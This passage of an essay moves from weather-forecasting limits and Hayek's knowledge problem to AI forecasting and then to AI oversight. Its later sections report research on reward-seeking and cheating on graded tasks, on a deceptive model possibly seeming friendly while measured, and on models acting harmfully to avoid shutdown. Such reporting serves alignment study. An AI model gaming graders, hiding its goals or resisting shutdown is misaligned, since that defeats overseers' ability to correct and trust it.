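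Later theory made the limit stricter, because the smallest errors grow fastest. Meteorologists call this rapid growth the butterfly effect. Suppose, for illustration, that halving the measurement error adds two days to a forecast, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. However many times forecasters halved the error, they would gain less than four days in total.

Machine learning has greatly reduced the computation needed for weather forecasts, but NOAA, the US weather agency, expects its AI models to extend useful forecasts by no more than 18 or 24 hours. CBS News reports that one new NOAA model produces a 16-day forecast with 0.3 percent of the computing that the agency's conventional model uses, not counting training.

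The models' accuracy was still a surprise, because one older estimate held that learning to forecast the weather from past records would take about 10³⁰ years of data, and current models train on about 40. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this accuracy to the training records, which average over small, fast movements of air. A model trained on them learns how those movements usually affect large weather systems without simulating them, and so avoids the errors that grow fastest. In one family of models, the version that advances a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances an hour at a time did so for only 2.0. An estimate of how much information a prediction needs can therefore be far off if it assumes the wrong method.

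Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. For 732 dates and times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting weather given to the model until its forecast came as close as possible to what had happened. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent. In 61 cases that they adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts met the usual standard of practical usefulness for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. They infer that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for at least that long.

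A forecaster couldn't have made these forecasts, because finding the right starting point required knowing the outcome. The adjustments also made up for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting points to a different model, its error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also caution that models like GraphCast lack the butterfly effect and may not magnify small errors as the real atmosphere does. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with real weather, not with another run of the model. Their experiment weakens the claim that no starting description could give a useful forecast beyond two weeks, but it doesn't show that better instruments would provide such a description. Even in GraphCast, errors eventually double about once a day, so a millionfold improvement in measurement would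 extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

Forecasting centres still work with the old limit. In *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) announced a model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead and noted that most information about the starting state is lost after about two weeks. From the second week to the sixth, the new model is about as accurate as the centre's conventional system. It relies on slow, large-scale patterns, one of which it can follow about eight days longer than the conventional system can. Four weeks ahead, it forecast that most of Europe would be about 1 °C warmer than normal in Christmas week 2026, which ECMWF describes as a shift in the odds. An energy company can use such a forecast to decide how much gas to buy, but it can't help someone choose a day for an outdoor wedding.

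### Knowledge that no planner has

Economists have argued for a century about whether a central office could plan an economy, and some treated this as a matter of solving enough equations. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek objected that no single mind has the figures to put into the equations. A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will soon be gone. Prices let other people act on such knowledge without having it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though few know why it is scarce.

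The Polish economist Oskar Lange had taken the other side in *The Computer and the Market*, an essay that appeared in 1967, after his death. He wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. This doesn't answer Hayek's objection, which would apply even to an infinitely fast computer.

People may also have reason to hide what they know. Suppose a planner has 80 tons of steel for two factories that need 60 and 40, and divides it in proportion to their managers' requests. If both managers report their needs honestly, the second factory gets 32 tons. If only the second manager exaggerates, claiming to need 80, that factory gets nearly 46, more than it can use, while the first gets only 34. The planner can't work out the true needs from the requests alone, however much computation it does.

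Sinclair Davidson applied Hayek's argument to AI in *The Economic Institutions of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He accepts that AI relieves bounded rationality in Simon's sense, since it can process far more data than any official. But he argues that central planning remains unworkable, for whole economies and inside firms, because AI doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar view in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023). He argues that algorithms often beat people when many past cases link known facts to outcomes, as in bail decisions, but do badly at predicting revolutions, hit songs or romantic attraction, which depend on chance encounters, moods and concealed preferences.

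The strongest reply is that AI reduces how much knowledge stays dispersed. Hayek's shipper had no practical way to report every half-empty vessel to a central office, but software now routinely records cargo space. An AI system could also interview every worker in a company, which no head office has time to do, and record know-how that nobody had written down. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig made a similar argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), and expected AI to favour more centralised organisations. A planner also wouldn't need perfect knowledge to do better than a market, because markets make mistakes too.

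This reply is convincing for knowledge that somebody has and is willing to share. It is weaker for the factory that exaggerates its needs, though a planner could check the claim against deliveries and output. It fails for knowledge that doesn't exist yet, such as whether people will like a product nobody has made. Someone has to make the product and offer it for sale to find out. A planner could run such trials too, but it would learn only as fast as the trials ran, so faster computers would make little difference.

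### Whether intelligence is worth less over longer periods

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans get longer. Over short periods, a sophisticated forecaster easily beats a simple rule. Over longer periods both get worse, until the forecaster does no better than the rule. They therefore expect AI to have a large advantage as an engineer, whose bridge or program others can test when it is finished, and little or none as a chief executive. A company run by a person with AI engineers and advisers should be able to compete with one run entirely by AI.

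They supported this with test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and doctors averaged 7.4, although the executives earned three times as much. But in the same data, executives' scores rose with company size, from 5.8 in the smallest group, which fits the opposite view about as well. Differences between people are also a weak guide to a system that may be far outside the human range.

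AI forecasts of world events now provide a better test. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. Its organisers concluded in July 2026 that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

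Critics dispute the claim of parity. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each month. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness and planned a new round with people for autumn 2026. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *the copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, reliably improved on that price.

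Equal accuracy at one forecasting distance doesn't show whether skill matters less at greater distances, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Hindustan Times cites 2015 research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, a horizon five times as long. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that some language models beat prediction markets well before an event and lost to them shortly before it. Barak and Edelman's argument would suggest the reverse, though the models may have lost near the event because markets react to news faster.

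*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) tested forecasts of numerical series and found evidence for both sides. Given only past values, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the simple rule of repeating the last season's figure at short range, but did 7.1 percent worse than the rule at medium range and 4.9 percent worse at long range, which is the pattern Barak and Edelman describe. The paper also compared the model with an agent that could use tools, giving both the same structured information about outside effects on the series. The agent's lead grew from 4.6 percent at short range to 14.3 percent at medium range and 22.9 percent at long range, so better use of the same information mattered more at longer ranges.

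Better forecasters, then, still gain a good deal when predicting months ahead, but there is almost no evidence about the span of years that Barak and Edelman had in mind. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly the shortest-range ones. Past human forecasts don't provide the missing evidence either, since Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that long-range forecasts were often too vague to score. In one discouraging case from 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, and it did so within months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

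A planner also needs to forecast what would happen if it took a certain action, and Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If a bad economy helps the opposition win an election and then continues, an opposition victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. A forecaster can try to separate causation from correlation by working through combinations of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for a team of people but not for an AI system, so more computing might make up for some of the missing information. To measure how well this works, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

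### Planning against other planners

Unlike the weather, people change their behavior in response to forecasts. Barak and Edelman argue that long-range strategy is so uncertain partly because it involves many interacting agents, each hard to predict. Rivals with good forecasts of their own make it even more uncertain.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. A player with unlimited computing power wins half the time against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, as often as a player who doesn't think at all. The same player could win far more often if the opponent chose by habit. A weaker agent can therefore protect itself by being unpredictable, but only in contests that depend on hiding the next move. Random moves wouldn't help in chess, where they are usually bad.

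Better forecasts may stop bringing an advantage once rivals have similar tools. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that a founder of the forecasting company Preseen used AI to turn US$35 into about US$1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. His co-founder expects AI systems to dominate such markets soon, leaving little profit for anyone without them. Prices would then already reflect most of what the systems can work out, so the public would have better forecasts, but even the systems' owners would earn less from being right.

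Other agents can also make the future easier to predict. A passenger can predict where the 9:14 train will be on a Tuesday three months from now more confidently than a meteorologist can predict whether it will be raining then. The railway's staff can't foresee each breakdown or late crew, but they keep to the timetable by dealing with these as they happen. Everyone who relies on the timetable can therefore plan further ahead than the staff can predict disruptions.

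## What limited computation implies for the goals and oversight of AI systems

People who rely on an AI system have to anticipate how it will fail. Limited computation might make its failures less dangerous, because a system that can't think everything through may be unable to pursue a harmful goal consistently. It might make them more dangerous if training with limited resources favours shortcuts that the designers never intended. Or it might only make failures harder to anticipate. There is some evidence for each view, though much of it comes from models much weaker than the best available in December 2026.

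### The hot-mess hypothesis

Many warnings about advanced AI assume that a very capable system would consistently pursue one goal, and that it might be the wrong one. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the "hot mess theory of intelligence". Pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, and he expected it to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

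The main evidence was a survey in which experts ranked animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence and by coherence, and judged the smarter ones less coherent. But the answers depend on what the experts took coherence to mean. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a later LessWrong post, noted that on this measure a thermostat is more coherent than Google. The survey result may show only that capable agents can pursue many complicated goals at once.

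*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that a system's influence matters more than its coherence. For example, a big company may be less coherent than it was with ten employees, but it can do far more damage.

Complexity theory gives another reason not to assume that an inconsistent agent is a weak one. Under Camara's trilemma, described earlier, there are many objectives for which an efficient agent that guarantees a fixed share of the best payoff must violate the consistency conditions of expected-utility theory. The agent would look incoherent because of the same method that lets it pursue its goal well.

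### Consistent and inconsistent errors

In 2026 a group that included Sohl-Dickstein tested the hypothesis on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same tasks repeatedly and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. "Error incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias, so its error incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but all from variance, so its error incoherence is 1.

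The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, and the tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to software repairs and safety tests. On all the tasks, error incoherence rose with the number of reasoning tokens or actions. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on hard questions their errors were no more consistent, and sometimes less.

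Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues suggest, based on these results, that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their hypothetical example, an AI system running a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Averaging several independent answers reduces variance, but nobody can repeat an irreversible project and average the results.

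### What the critics dispute

In the LessWrong post, RobertM objects that error incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. In an invented example, a better model cuts squared bias from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4. Its total error falls from 18 to 5, but its error incoherence rises from 50 to 80 percent, so it scores as less coherent even though both bias and variance fell.

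RobertM also reads the results on model size differently. In most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as those of smaller models. With Google's Gemma 3 models, consistency improved with size on four of five groups of questions and fell slightly on the hardest group.

A co-author of the study replied to RobertM's post and apologised for sloppy wording in the online summary, which the group then revised. The co-author still defended the main finding about long tasks, and argued that developers work hard to reduce total error but make no real effort to change how much of it is bias and how much is variance. RobertM also worried that a deceptive model could seem friendly while researchers measured it. The study can't settle that, because its method needs tasks with known right answers and so can't measure hidden goals.

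Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the finding about long tasks. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found the longer ones less consistent though about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* replies that a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the listed answers, while longer arguments can support more of them. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the question, whatever model was answering. This is a fair objection to blaming the models' reasoning, but it matters less to an overseer, who can expect long attempts to fail in more varied ways whatever the cause.

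In software work, it is also hard to tell whether long runs cause incoherence or result from it. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 failed attempts by coding agents and classed 63.7 percent of failures in the longest quarter of runs as incoherent, compared with 21.7 percent in the shortest quarter. Some agents probably ran longer because they were already struggling. In about a tenth of the failures, the agent wrote a nearly correct repair and then spoiled it with further changes, and this was equally common in short and long runs.

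Models' stated preferences, by contrast, are more consistent in larger models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles became rarer as models grew, and appeared in under 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest. This is compatible with the hot-mess results, since an agent can have settled preferences and still make different errors each time it tries to act on them.

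Inconsistent failures are less likely to combine into a plan, which is an advantage for safety, but they are harder to find by testing. A consistent fault shows up the first time a tester tries the situation that triggers it. If an agent instead fails disastrously in one run out of 1,000, a hundred test runs will show no failure about 90 percent of the time, and a million runs in use will produce about a thousand failures.

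### What limited training favours

Developers have limited computing power for training, and this may affect what kind of agent they get. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), before language-model agents existed. In a simplified version, training has N units of effort to spend on m kinds of task. It can put x units into a general ability to plan, which adds f(x) to performance on every task, and divide the rest among special tricks for each task:

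performance per task = f(x) + (N − x)/m

Suppose N is 100 and f(x) is the square root of x. The best split then puts only 1 unit into general planning when there are two kinds of task, 25 units when there are ten, and all 100 units when there are twenty or more.

Hubinger and colleagues argued that, in agents that plan, limited computation favours goals that are easy to evaluate. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but a child who stubs a toe doesn't have to calculate how the injury will affect future generations. Pain is a quick proxy that is usually good enough, though it can fail in new surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues also noted that planning takes time when the agent acts, so a strong demand for speed favours fixed responses over planning.

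Researchers have since begun to describe these pressures with equations borrowed from biology. If a trait appears in a share p of a model's attempts, the covariance between the trait and the reward is

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

By the Price equation, a standard description of natural selection, a trait spreads when the covariance between having the trait and scoring well is positive. If attempts with the trait score 0.2 higher on average, the covariance is 0.048 when 40 percent of attempts show it but only about 0.0002 when one in a thousand does. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher scores. In a simple model, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with the quality that earned reward. Positively correlated traits spread, negatively correlated ones declined,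 and a trait that no available action displayed could not spread or decline.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

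An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. Training reinforces a trick for one kind of task only on that task, but it can reinforce a habit of thinking about the grader on every task. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail over the tricks. But *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking earns more from the outset and carries over well between tasks, and it warns against taking the model's details too seriously.

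The effect of variety is thus derived from assumptions, though observations support parts of the argument. Van der Weij and colleagues checked their framework against several kinds of training, and researchers have seen models reason about reward unprompted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. With only one run, we can't separate the effect of varied training from the effect of more training.

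The habit of cheating may also stay confined to graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed tasks they could find. It learned to cheat on graded tasks in general, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tests without hacking or grading. It misbehaved on those tests only when the researchers presented them as graded tasks.

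Good habits can spread in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models safer* reports that a little training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being improved a model's results on 44 of 53 tests. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favour, and it is far from certain that any will arise. Scarce computation favours general strategies, but whether training favours a harmful one depends largely on how well the grading matches what people want.

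### Instructions with gaps

The designers who write an AI system's goals and grading schemes are bounded agents too. If thirty yes-or-no facts could matter to a decision, there are about a billion possible situations, and writing an instruction for each would take about 34 years at one per second.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared this problem to contract law in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Contracts have gaps because the parties can't foresee every contingency, and describing the ones they do foresee takes time and money. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and someone puts a vase in its way. A human worker would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention it, because shared norms, and courts if necessary, supply the missing terms. A robot guided only by its stated reward would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell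 and Hadfield concluded that AI systems need some way to draw on those norms.

Language models have learned a lot about norms from human writing, so a current model would probably avoid breaking the vase. This knowledge helps less when people disagree or when a situation is so new that no norm exists.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, so the company relies on narrower tests and on observing models in use. The two methods can give different results. Models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Even so, models that did better on the tests tended to do better in use.

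An overseer who checks a random 1 percent of an agent's actions has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful action if there are a hundred, but only a 1 percent chance of seeing a disastrous action if there is just one. It therefore makes sense to check hard-to-undo actions before the agent takes them and to sample the rest.

### Firm rules and case-by-case judgement

An agent with unlimited computation and sound values wouldn't need firm rules, because it could work out the best action in every case. A bounded agent makes mistakes, and these matter most when real exceptions are rare. Suppose breaking a rule is justified in one case out of 10,000, and the agent misjudges 1 percent of cases. Over 10,000 cases, an agent that follows its own judgement will break the rule rightly about once and wrongly about a hundred times. A firm rule does better unless breaking it in the one real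 exception would do more good than the hundred mistakes do harm. Rules also help overseers, who can often check whether an agent followed a rule more easily than they can repeat its calculation.

When exceptions are common, letting the agent use its judgement is probably better than having it always follow the rule. If breaking the rule is justified in 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, the same agent breaks it correctly 990 times and wrongly 90 times.

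The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 combines the two approaches. It replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept a few firm rules for especially high-stakes matters, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. These rules resemble the filter in Bratman's design for agents, since they remove options before Claude weighs the rest. They only forbid actions, so Claude can always obey all of them at once by declining. When other aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it.

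People who write firm rules can't foresee every situation either, so a rule will sometimes forbid the right action. The constitution includes firm rules despite this risk, for the sake of reliability. Declining a request can also do harm, for instance when someone urgently needs help. The agent must also use judgement to decide whether a rule applies.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* describes an experiment in which Chloe Li and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed the reasons for their intended behaviour before training them on examples of it. They then tested the models in scenarios where an agent learns that it faces shutdown and could do something harmful to prevent it. For one model, the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 54 to 7 percent. Models that had learned only rules tended to reinterpret them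 to excuse harmful acts. Specific guidance also worked better than vague advice to behave like an ethical person. The researchers hadn't tested whether the benefits survive reinforcement learning.

Adding rules can also cause problems, because a model has to apply them all with limited attention. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) notes that models carry out instructions less well as the load grows. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in models that judge whether an answer breaks a rule. In one case, an AI system had told a user to try giving a 10-year-old melatonin for a few weeks, without suggesting they consult a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the answer against a rule on regulated advice alone, but not when it checked the answer against the whole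 rulebook, which included that rule.

The judges nearly always erred towards leniency, and they became less consistent as the number of rules grew. Further training and clearer wording reliably helped, but telling them to reason in a structured way did not. A developer who adds a rule for each new contingency may therefore weaken the enforcement of existing rules.
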